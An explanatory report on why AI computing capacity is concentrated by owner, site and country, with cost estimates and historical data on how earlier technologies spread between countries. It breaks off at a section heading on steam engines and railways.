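# Why AI Computing Is Concentrated When Earlier Technologies Spread Cheaply

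## What is concentrated, and what it means for a technology to spread cheaply

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and coding assistants run on specialised computer chips. The companies behind the most capable systems use hundreds of thousands of these chips, in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a city. Researchers call the computing capacity used to develop and run AI systems "compute". Five American companies, usually called "hyperscalers" (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle), own more than 70 percent of the world's compute, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

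Many people contrast this with the personal computer and the mobile phone. Those machines started out expensive but became cheap enough for billions of people to own, whereas each generation of leading AI models seems to need larger and more expensive computing facilities than the last. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how this could reinforce itself. High fixed costs favour firms that can pay for large projects out of their own funds or reserve scarce capacity years ahead. Those firms use their compute to build better models, which attract customers whose payments fund the next round of machines. *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC*, from the American research institution Brookings, instead predicts that personal AI systems will bring the kind of variety that followed the personal computer.

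People disagree here partly about facts and partly because "concentrated" and "spread" each refer to several things, which can change in opposite directions.

### One request, from a phone to a data centre and back

Suppose someone in New York types a 100-word question into a chatbot app whose maker runs its models in Texas. The phone does very little of the computing. According to *Day in the life of a prompt* (2026), a white paper from the network-equipment maker Cisco, the text crosses the internet to a point of entry, where routing software picks a group of servers. A program then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as numbers. A scheduler batches the request with other people's so that the same chips can serve many users at once.

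Those chips hold the model, a very long list of numbers called parameters. They process the whole question together, then produce the answer roughly one word at a time. Running a finished model to answer requests is called inference. *AI Hardware*, a University of Illinois course text, gives the rule of thumb that each word takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. It puts high-end models of March 2026 at between 400 billion and 4 trillion parameters. With 400 billion parameters, a word takes about 800 billion operations and a 125-word answer takes about 100 trillion, which is close to the figure for a chatbot's reply in *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026).

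Distance adds little to the time a user waits for an answer. A signal travels the 2,500 kilometres from Texas to New York in about 12.5 milliseconds, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, while a model that writes 100 words a second takes ten seconds to write a 1,000-word answer. For most purposes, the machines can therefore be very far from the people who use them.

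AI chips are processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Nvidia designs the best-known ones, and Google and Amazon design their own. A single chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Operators mount the chips in racks. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 chips, is a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts. A cluster is a set of racks with links fast enough for all the chips to work on one job.

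Chips of different generations run at very different speeds, so simply counting them can mislead. Analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip from 2022. In Epoch AI's version, one million Google TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Electric power is the other common measure of size. A megawatt is a million watts and a gigawatt is a billion. The whole building draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, because servers, networks and cooling need power too. At 1,000 watts a chip, one megawatt supports about 500 chips and one gigawatt about 500,000. Seattle uses about a gigawatt on average. Epoch AI estimates that a site with a gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $8.5 billion a year, with the purchase price spread over the equipment's life.

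Such a place is large because of the number of requests it handles and because of training, the computation that produces the model. Ostrovsky estimates that a single reply uses about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. One 1,000-watt chip uses that much in about two seconds. Training a recent leading model takes around 10²⁶ operations (a 1 with 26 zeros), as many as a trillion replies of the kind just described, or a thousand questions from each of a billion people. A 2024 iPad Pro would need some 400,000 years to train Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI. Developers also use many times more compute on experiments and abandoned models than on the final training run.

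A company can spread inference over many sites because replies to different users are separate jobs. The chips in a training run, however, have to keep exchanging results, which gives developers a reason to put them close together.

### Site, country, owner and user

"AI compute is concentrated" can mean that a large share of it is at one site, is in one country, belongs to one owner, or serves one user. "User" here means the company whose models run on the chips, not the person who uses those models.

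The data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, shows why owners and users need separate counts. According to Epoch AI's site records, Amazon owns it and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses it. The same records list a campus in the United Arab Emirates owned by the Emirati company G42 and used by OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT. Counting by owner assigns those chips to Amazon and G42, while counting by user assigns them to Anthropic and OpenAI. Both are leading developers, but they hardly appear in a table of owners because they rent nearly all their compute.

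An owner's nationality does not show where its chips are. American hyperscalers often build data centers abroad, and Epoch AI keeps a separate database of chip imports to estimate where chips are.

The four can change independently. For example, a firm might move a million chips from one campus to ten, each in a different country and holding 100,000 chips. The largest site would then be a tenth of its former size, and no country would have more than a tenth of the chips, but the firm would still own all of them. Use would be as concentrated as ownership if the firm rented every chip to one developer, and far less concentrated if it rented them to a thousand. Location can also be concentrated when ownership is not, as when ten rival firms build in the same county because power is cheap there.

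Countries can also depend on chip makers. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports on a University of Oxford study of compute that was located in a few regions, supplied by a handful of cloud providers, and run almost entirely on one company's chips. A country could own every data centre within its borders and still rely on that company for replacement chips.

### Two measures of concentration

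The simpler measure is the combined share of the largest five: add up the five biggest shares. The other is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, which takes in every owner and gives large ones extra weight. To compute it, square each owner's percentage share and add the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is 100², or 10,000, with a single owner and approaches zero with very many small owners. Some writers use shares between zero and one instead, as ProMarket's *An Explainer on How Market Concentration Is Measured* (2024) notes, so the maximum is 1.

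Take two invented countries, each with nine owners of compute.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of the five largest owners (%) | 25, 20, 15, 10, 10 | 60, 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Shares of the other four (%) | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Combined share of the largest five | 80% | 80% |
| HHI | 1,550 | 3,800 |

For Country A, the sum is 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 + 100, plus four times 25. The five largest owners hold 80 percent in both countries, but Country B's index is more than twice as high because it has one dominant owner. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized owners that would produce the same index, which is about 6.5 for Country A and 2.6 for Country B.

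American competition authorities generally treat a market that scores between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and one that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*. A market split equally among five firms scores 2,000, so it counts as highly concentrated. The authorities use these bands to judge mergers between competing sellers. The bands are only a rough guide here, because a stock of chips, some of which the owner keeps for its own models, is not that kind of market.

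Both measures also depend on who counts as one owner. Epoch AI groups all mainland Chinese companies into a single category in its ownership data, and many smaller owners into "Other". If a statistician counted the four small owners of Country A as one owner with 20 percent, the HHI would rise from 1,550 to 1,850 and the share of the largest five from 80 to 90 percent. The country would then count as "highly concentrated", even though no chips had changed owners.

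### Using a technology and producing it

When people say that the mobile phone spread, they mean that billions of people own and use one, though hardly any of them could make one. Measured by use, AI has also spread very fast. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users by June 2026, according to Ostrovsky's figures. A desktop computer is a product and a gigawatt data center campus is a plant, so it is fairer to compare the phone with the chatbot and the chip factory with the campus.

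This doesn't remove the worry, though. The owner of a personal computer has the machine at home, can run old software on it for years and can write new software with it, so it is both a consumer good and a means of production. Someone with a chatbot account has neither the model nor the chips, and the provider can raise the price, replace the model or close the account.

Open-weight models fall in between. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify them. The best ones that fit on a consumer graphics chip trail the leading models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Someone who downloads such a model has a working copy that no company can withdraw, but still depends on somebody with a large cluster to train the next one.

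### Entry cost and the cost of a fixed capability

"Getting cheaper" is similarly ambiguous, since it can refer to two different costs. Entry cost is what a newcomer must spend to produce a model as good as the current best. The cost of a fixed capability is what a developer must spend to reach a given level of performance, such as that of the best model from three years ago.

Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Meanwhile, the price of running a model at a given level of performance has been falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects estimates of the decline that range from a factor of about three to a factor of a thousand a year.

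Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out why both can happen together. An investment of i dollars buys a number of operations, f_h(i), and training turns those operations into performance:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Better chips raise f_h and better algorithms raise f_a, so reaching a given performance costs less each year. The paper calls this the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given sum also buys more performance each year. This performance effect helps large investors as well as small ones, so the biggest spender stays ahead unless performance hits a ceiling.

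In the invented figures below, spending at the frontier triples every year while the cost of any fixed capability falls to a quarter.

| Year | Matching the current best model | Matching the best model of year 0 | Matching the previous year's best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | – |
| 1 | $300 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| 2 | $900 million | $6.3 million | $75 million |
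| 3 | $2,700 million | $1.6 million | $225 million |

By year 3, the entry cost has risen 27-fold and the cost of the old capability has fallen 64-fold. A reader who looks at only one of these columns will conclude that AI is becoming either unaffordable or nearly free, depending on the column.

The last column bears on an observation in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, that "a determined state can always build last year's model". In this example it can, but the price triples each year. A developer whose budget stays at $100 million falls further behind, from about five months after one year to sixteen months after three.

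Copying could allow AI to spread cheaply. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) describes a scenario in which the cost of reaching the previous frontier falls toward a few million dollars, even as the cost of a frontier training run rises from $1.5 billion to at least $18 billion. Followers spend less because they start from open-weight models that others have paid to train. This projection depends on someone continuing to release such models.

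A sixteen-month lag may also matter less than it sounds. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a developer with a constant $1,000 budget to one whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. Each extra unit of compute improves a model's predictions of text by less than the last. In the paper's calculation, the gap between the two developers' models widens at first, then shrinks as both approach the limit of how well any model can predict human text. Among actual models, cheap-to-run ones caught up with the best on one benchmark, but the data on training were inconclusive. Gundlach and colleagues are also unsure whether the result holds for systems that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, where no fixed body of human text sets the limit. Pilz and colleagues point out that a small lead can still be very valuable in direct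 competition, such as trading.

### The claims that the evidence must settle

The contrast between AI and earlier technologies rests on four claims, and each could fail while the others hold.

One claim is that compute is concentrated. Testing it requires separate counts for owners, sites and countries, because five owners could hold a large share of compute spread across many sites and countries.

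A second claim is that earlier technologies were not concentrated. A fair test of it would compare use with use and facilities with facilities, for technologies at similar ages. Brookings' *AI seems everywhere but regional readiness is uneven* cites research by the economist Aakash Kalyani and colleagues which suggests that a new technology can take around 50 years to spread fully from the places where it began. Today's mobile phones may therefore be the wrong comparison for an industry as young as AI.

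The contrast also assumes that the causes of concentration will last. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, doubt this because they think demand may shift to smaller models on people's own devices, and that the building boom could come to resemble the fibre-optic cable glut of the early 2000s. A shortage of chips or grid connections can ease within years, but if large plants are cheaper per unit of work, concentration could persist long after the shortages end.

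The final claim is that control follows from concentrated compute. At New Carlisle, Amazon could in principle cut off the machines, Anthropic decides how the models on them behave, and the United States government has legal authority over both companies. Schneier and Sanders see the danger mainly in the AI companies' wealth and political influence, which could remain intact even if opponents of data centres stopped many of them from being built.

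## Counts of AI compute by place, owner and cost

No public register of AI chips exists, so researchers estimate the numbers from chip makers' revenue, satellite photographs, building permits and what companies choose to disclose. Each source is incomplete in a different way. Revenue shows roughly who bought the chips but rarely where they went, and researchers can't tell from a photograph of a building who rents the machines inside.

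### Owners

To count who owns AI chips, Epoch AI first calculates how many were sold by dividing chip makers' reported revenue by the average prices that analysts report. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, also reports what share of its data centre revenue comes from its largest customers. From 2024 to early 2026, the top four or five accounted for around half. Epoch AI divides that half among the companies using financial analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital spending.

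The check sometimes changes the answer. Analysts' figures for 2024 gave Meta about 11 percent of Nvidia's data centre revenue. Had Meta stayed at 11 percent in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of its capital spending in a year when it was rapidly expanding its AI work. That seemed unlikely, so Epoch AI raised the figure to about 13 percent. It also allows for discounts. Hyperscalers pay perhaps 5 to 10 percent less per server than other buyers, so their money buys more chips than the average price implies. For buyers who make up a share h of the market and get a discount d, the correction is

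(1 − h × d) / (1 − d)

With h at one half, this adds between 3 and 6 percent to the hyperscalers' chip counts.

By this method, Epoch AI finds that the five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024. (Some of its earlier posts say about two thirds.) Their share of Nvidia's chips is lower, around 60 percent. Their overall share is higher because it includes Google's and Amazon's own chips, all of which Epoch AI assigns to the company that designed them. That simplification was reasonable through 2025 but will become less accurate, because outside customers such as Anthropic are due to start buying Google's chips.

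Five firms together own 71 percent of the world's AI compute, but none dominates the others, so ownership looks less concentrated when measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Google owns about a quarter of the world total and Meta about a tenth, which leaves about 36 percent for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together. If those three had equal shares, the index would be about 1,200 with smaller owners included. An uneven split among the three would raise it somewhat. American competition authorities would call 1,200 moderately concentrated, and a market with about eight equal owners would have the same index.

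CoreWeave is probably the largest owner of Nvidia chips after the five. It is a "neocloud", a company whose main business is renting out AI chips, and it had about 850,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 4 percent of the world total. Because CoreWeave is publicly traded and does little else, its reported revenue is an unusually good check on Epoch AI's chip count. The count implies revenue of about $4.9 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion. xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, had about 550,000 H100-equivalents. Most of the rest belongs to dozens of smaller neoclouds, Chinese companies, and projects promoted by governments outside the United States, but nobody has published a full breakdown.

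Smuggling is the largest known gap in these counts. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese buyers obtained between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025 in breach of American export controls. Its median estimate for their legal purchases from Nvidia since 2022 is 400,000, so the illegal purchases may exceed the legal ones. Most of the smuggled chips seem to have passed through server assemblers and small Asian cloud companies. If so, counting them would raise China's share but barely change that of the hyperscalers.

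"Owner" is also a loose term here. Epoch AI assigns a data centre to the technology company behind it even when outside investors hold part of it, as they do at some of xAI's sites and will at Hyperion, a campus that Meta is building in Louisiana. The 71 percent is therefore a better guide to who controls the machines than to who paid for them. That share may not keep rising. Nvidia told investors that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter that ended in January 2026.

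### Users and their landlords

Counting users is harder because companies rarely publish their rental contracts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five frontier developers, companies that build the most capable models of their time.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of all running chips | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
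| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% | SpaceX |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) shows that the evidence behind these rows is very uneven. OpenAI has disclosed that it used 0.2 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into chip counts by assuming that OpenAI's chips follow the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

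Anthropic has not published its computing capacity. The main evidence is a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor and so not a neutral source, told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. That would be about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Both figures could be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or rents cheaper chips. Epoch AI's ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are so wide because it has to guess how each parent company divides its chips between the laboratory and everything else. DeepMind may well have had more compute than OpenAI.

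Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Their share of the world total on the same date depends on which total is used. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, but chips take weeks or months to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the number running at about 16 million if the delay is three months and 12 million if it is six. The developers' figures describe running chips, so 16 million is a better comparison than 20 million, and it gives the five a share of about 38 percent. With 12 million, their share would be 51 percent.

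The five biggest known users use a much smaller share of AI compute than the five biggest owners hold. Much of the rest is used to select posts and advertisements on services such as Instagram. Some runs open-weight models or smaller developers' models, and some is used for work on images, biology and robots. Nobody has good figures for how the hyperscalers divide their chips among renting them out, supplying their own labs and running their other products.

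AI companies rent compute from their rivals. OpenAI first rented from Microsoft and has since added Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. Google rents chips to Anthropic, which competes with Google's own DeepMind. Meta owns more compute than OpenAI rented in 2025, but it still signed large rental deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Microsoft rents from neoclouds and passes some of that capacity on to its own customers. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that xAI built for its own models, and part of its successor, Colossus 2. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year, about twice its entire compute bill for 2025.

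Use of compute may become more concentrated. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if two developers together held 20 percent of the world's compute and kept growing at that faster rate, they would have 40 percent after two and a half years and around 80 percent after five. It offers this only as an illustration, since two years of data are too few to establish a trend. Still, developers can't grow faster than the chip industry for long before they absorb most of its output.

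### Countries

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 large systems that operated between 2019 and early 2025, found through company announcements, rankings and other public records. Each system stood on one campus, used AI chips and, when it started up, had at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading machine. The paper estimates that these systems represent 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

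The clearest result is a shift from public to private ownership. Companies had less than 40 percent of these machines' total performance in 2019 and about 80 percent in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to 15 percent. The leading machine in 2019, Summit, belonged to an American national laboratory, had 27,648 AI chips and cost about $200 million. In March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and hardware worth about $7 billion. The largest public machine at that time had 22 percent of Colossus's performance. Governments publish more about their computers than companies do, so incomplete coverage is unlikely to have created this shift, and the true private share is probably higher.

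The United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance in the dataset in March 2025, and China had about 15 percent. These shares are less certain because the dataset includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. According to the paper, a single additional system could noticeably change the distribution. The ratio between the two countries also depends on the unit. It is five to one for 16-bit arithmetic but nearly eight to one in H100-equivalents, which give chips credit for faster 8-bit arithmetic if they support it. In H100-equivalents, the United States had 850,000, China 110,000 and the European Union 50,000.

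*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institution, likewise puts the United States' share of AI compute at around 75 percent in 2025 and the European Union's at less than 5 percent. These figures are so close to the previous estimate that the two may share underlying data, so they may not be independent confirmation. According to the paper, Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to hold less computing power than Amazon's New Carlisle campus.

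Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) built a newer inventory of data centres for *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*. They needed to know where AI uses electricity to estimate its emissions. They compiled 9,946 data centres of all kinds from nearly 15,000 web pages, of which only 181 had direct public evidence of AI hardware or AI work. They trained a statistical model on those 181 to recognise the physical signs of an AI facility, such as high power use per rack and liquid cooling, and used it to find likely AI sites among the rest. Sites with no public evidence stayed "unresolved", since missing evidence does not prove that they have no AI chips. Borderline sites count with a weight between zero and one.

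| | 2024 | 2030 (projected from documented plans) |
|---|---|---|
| World AI data centre capacity | 13.8 GW | 48.5 GW |
| United States | 9.2 GW (67%) | 35.3 GW (73%) |
| Texas | 1.9 GW | 12.1 GW |
| China | – | 2.5 GW (5%) |
| United Kingdom | – | 1.4 GW (3%) |

In the projection, Texas has almost as much capacity as all countries outside the United States combined, and the ten largest national markets have 93 percent.

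The 2024 total is consistent with the sales data. If the world's stock tripled in 2025 to 20 million H100-equivalents, it was just under 7 million at the end of 2024. An H100 with its share of servers and networking draws about 1,450 watts, and cooling and other losses add 20 to 40 percent. The whole stock would therefore have drawn 12 to 14 gigawatts, assuming every chip sold was running.

The 2030 total looks too low. Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centres that already have a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, and it estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI compute as of December 2026. If the database covers about the same share of power, the world has about 44 gigawatts now. The uncertainty in the coverage estimate gives a range of 26 to 68 gigawatts, but even the low end would leave little growth for the following four years. Xie and colleagues could include only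 documented plans, and far fewer developers have published plans for 2029 than for 2027.

This also affects the national shares, because a country whose developers announce projects early and file public permits will look bigger than one whose developers disclose little. China's 5 percent may reflect what Chinese operators publish more than what they will build. But independent evidence suggests that Chinese sites are much smaller than American ones. A November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

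The American share of sites (73 percent in 2030) is measured by location, while the hyperscalers' share of chips (71 percent in 2025) is measured by owner, so only the second includes places such as Oracle's data centre on the Indonesian island of Batam. American firms probably control a larger share of compute than the share located in the United States.

### Sites

The best counts of large data centres rely on how hard the buildings are to hide. Epoch AI finds candidate sites through news reports and permits, then buys satellite images of them. AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually stands outside the building or on its roof, where an analyst can count and measure the fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, estimates cooling capacity from the fans. Epoch AI then divides that capacity by an allowance for heat from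 other equipment to estimate how much power the computers use. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, and a permit document gave almost exactly the same figure.

About 80 percent of the power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The method works less well on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious external cooling, and it misses small sites. The data could cover as little as 30 percent of the world's compute or as much as 79 percent. The largest campuses are the least likely to be missed, so the data are more reliable for them than for the world total.

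The record for AI compute at a single site has doubled about every seven months, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 1 held about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, New Carlisle held 470,000 in December 2025, and Colossus 2 now holds 1,475,000.

Yet New Carlisle's 470,000 were just under 3 percent of the 16 million running worldwide at the time. The five largest known sites had about 10 percent, compared with 71 percent for the five largest owners. The top site's share has probably not changed much since, because a world stock that triples each year doubles every seven and a half months, nearly the same pace as the record for the largest site. If the world's stock has grown two- or threefold in 2026, Colossus 2 holds between 3 and 5 percent of it.

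Xie and colleagues' projection seems to contradict this. Its four largest campuses account for 10.1 gigawatts in 2030, or 21 percent of the total. They are Project Matador and Stargate Abilene in Texas, Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, and Wildcat Ridge in Pennsylvania. Part of the difference is that the 21 percent combines four campuses, which average about 5 percent each. The rest comes from comparing plans with working machines. Of the four, only Abilene is among today's largest sites, with about a million H100-equivalents. Hyperion had no chips running in Epoch AI's June 2026 data, which gave January 2028 as the expected opening date for its first phase. Project Matador and Wildcat Ridge were not in those data. If the projected total of 48.5 gigawatts is too low, as it seems to be, the 21 percent is too high, because the missing projects would add to the total but not to these four campuses.

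Xie and colleagues sensibly discount each project according to how far it has advanced, but projects can fall behind schedule or run ahead of it. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio to reach a million H100-equivalents by October. It now has about 770,000. Colossus 2 was due to have 1.1 million in July and has since gone well past that.

### What a gigawatt costs, and what the owners are spending

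Epoch AI currently estimates that a data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs $38 billion to build. Servers and networks account for $26 billion, and the building, land and utility works for the other $12 billion. The utility works include the substations that connect the site to the grid, but electricity is a running cost. Epoch AI has a separate model that puts equipment, buildings and electricity on a yearly basis. In that model, each dollar of computing equipment, which wears out or becomes obsolete quickly, costs about 24 cents a year, and each dollar of building costs 13 cents, including the cost of finance. For electricity, the model assumes that the computers run at 71 percent of capacity, that cooling and other losses add 14 percent, and that power costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour.

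| | To build | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networks | $26 billion | $6.2 billion |
| Building, land and utility works | $12 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Electricity | – | $0.6 billion |

Adding small amounts for staff, maintenance and taxes brings the total to about the $8.5 billion a year that Epoch AI reports. Electricity makes up about 7 percent of that. The lifespan of the chips has a much larger effect. The yearly cost rises to about $13 billion if they last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. The model is of a site that takes all its power from the grid, so a campus that builds its own gas plant would pay more.

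Other estimates of the building cost vary widely. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gave $44 billion before the revision. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that the brokerage Bernstein estimated about $35 billion in late 2025, while Nvidia was telling investors $50 to $60 billion. Bernstein suspected that Nvidia was assuming later, more expensive generations of chips. The estimates also differ in how they define a gigawatt. Epoch AI's $38 billion is for a gigawatt that powers only the computers, and the cost falls to about $30 billion if the gigawatt also has to power the cooling.

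Colossus 2 has 1,246 megawatts of computing equipment, which would cost about $47 billion at $38 billion per gigawatt. Pilz and colleagues calculated in 2025 that the hardware cost of the leading machine was doubling every year and would reach $200 billion by 2030 if the trend continued.

Few companies can spend on that scale. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). For all of 2026, Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Google $195 to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 to $145 billion, a total of $720 to $740 billion. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) extrapolated from earlier quarters and projected that the hyperscalers would spend $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027.

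These totals overstate spending on AI. The companies do not report AI spending separately, and a large minority of Amazon's capital spending goes to warehouses and other retail facilities. At $38 billion per gigawatt, all of the four companies' 2026 spending would build about 19 gigawatts of AI sites, so they must be building less than that. US investment in data centres, computing hardware and networking is a narrower measure. Epoch AI puts it at 1.4 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its share before the AI boom.

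Commitments for future years are even larger. The five hyperscalers have disclosed more than $3 trillion in leases, construction, energy and equipment purchases, according to 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026). This source is weak evidence because it is a short machine-written summary on a Chinese financial news site. It lists more than $1 trillion for Google's parent company Alphabet, nearly eight times the figure of a year earlier, and over $800 billion for Meta.

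Frontier developers mostly commit to renting compute. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending. Anthropic's compute bill reportedly rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second, and in April it signed agreements with Amazon and Google to expand its capacity by several gigawatts.

Adding the developers' commitments to those of the hyperscalers would count many of the same machines twice. When OpenAI promises to pay Oracle rent, and Oracle orders chips from Nvidia to fulfil the contract, both sums pay for the same chips. Commitments also overlap among the hyperscalers, as when Meta rents from Google. Commitments can also exceed what suppliers manage to build. In October 2026 Microsoft lowered its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion because outside companies were late in delivering capacity.

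## Historical records of how earlier technologies spread and what they cost

Economists have estimated how quickly dozens of technologies reached other countries, and historians have recorded who paid for the machines and who only bought their output. People who contrast AI with earlier technologies usually have in mind the personal computer and the mobile phone, which may be unusual cases.

### How long technologies took to reach other countries

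In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over the last two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, and that the delay was shorter for newer technologies.

For most countries, nobody recorded when the first steamship or telephone arrived, so the economists Comin and Hobijn inferred each technology's arrival date from how its use grew afterwards. Use of a new technology climbs steeply at first and then more slowly. If shipping tonnage is still climbing steeply in Japan after it has levelled off in the United States, Japan probably started later. The economists fitted a growth curve to American data, which they trusted most, and then calculated the starting date that best explained every other country's figures.

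An earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008), found a slightly higher average lag of 47 years and used merchant steam and motor ships as an example. The American figures fit a start in 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent. Argentina's fit 1868, Japan's 1901 and Nigeria's 1959. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries in the draft's data, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. For each decade later that a technology was invented, the average time it took to reach a country fell by 4.3 years. Adoption sped up throughout the two centuries, so digital technology can't have started the trend.

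For almost a third of the 1,278 country-technology pairs with enough data, the method estimated an adoption date more than ten years before the technology was invented. Comin and Hobijn dropped those pairs and some with imprecise estimates, which left 836. Wars and decolonisation caused some of the odd adoption curves, so the remaining sample probably leans towards countries with calmer histories.

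An adoption lag also doesn't measure how many people benefited. A country with one power station and a few hundred street lamps counts as having adopted electricity. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) therefore also estimated intensity of use, which is roughly the long-run level of use relative to the average for 17 Western countries, adjusted for national income. Across 25 technologies in 139 countries, the average lag was 42 years and the average intensity was 47 percent of the Western level.

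| Technology | Invented | Average lag (years) | Average intensity of use (Western countries = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75 |
| Railway freight | 1825 | 69 | 72 |
| Telephones | 1876 | 49 | 34 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47 |

The lags shrink to almost nothing, but the last column doesn't improve. On Comin and Mestieri's trend, a technology invented a century after another has about 40 percent lower relative intensity outside the West. In their simulations, the two kinds of delay together account for three quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries since 1820.

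This seems to conflict with *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, in which Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries' use of a typical technology converges by about 4 percent a year. Both findings can be true if poor countries slowly catch up on each technology but end up with a larger remaining gap on newer ones. The paper also found that use of a typical technology varies about five times as much between countries as income does.

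In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the data to 31 technologies and found that developing economies used mobile phones 43 percent as intensively as advanced ones. 4G networks appear to be an exception, with use 35 percent higher in developing economies, but this figure counts everyone who lives within range of a signal. A poor country with full coverage probably scores above the advanced level because the calculation adjusts for its lower income. Measures of AI use could easily confuse access with use in the same way, since anyone with an internet connection can reach a chatbot.

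Technologies spread at an increasing pace, but few spread cheaply to everyone. These data also don't show who owned the producing plant or what it cost. Finding that out requires looking at each technology separately.

### Steam engines and railways

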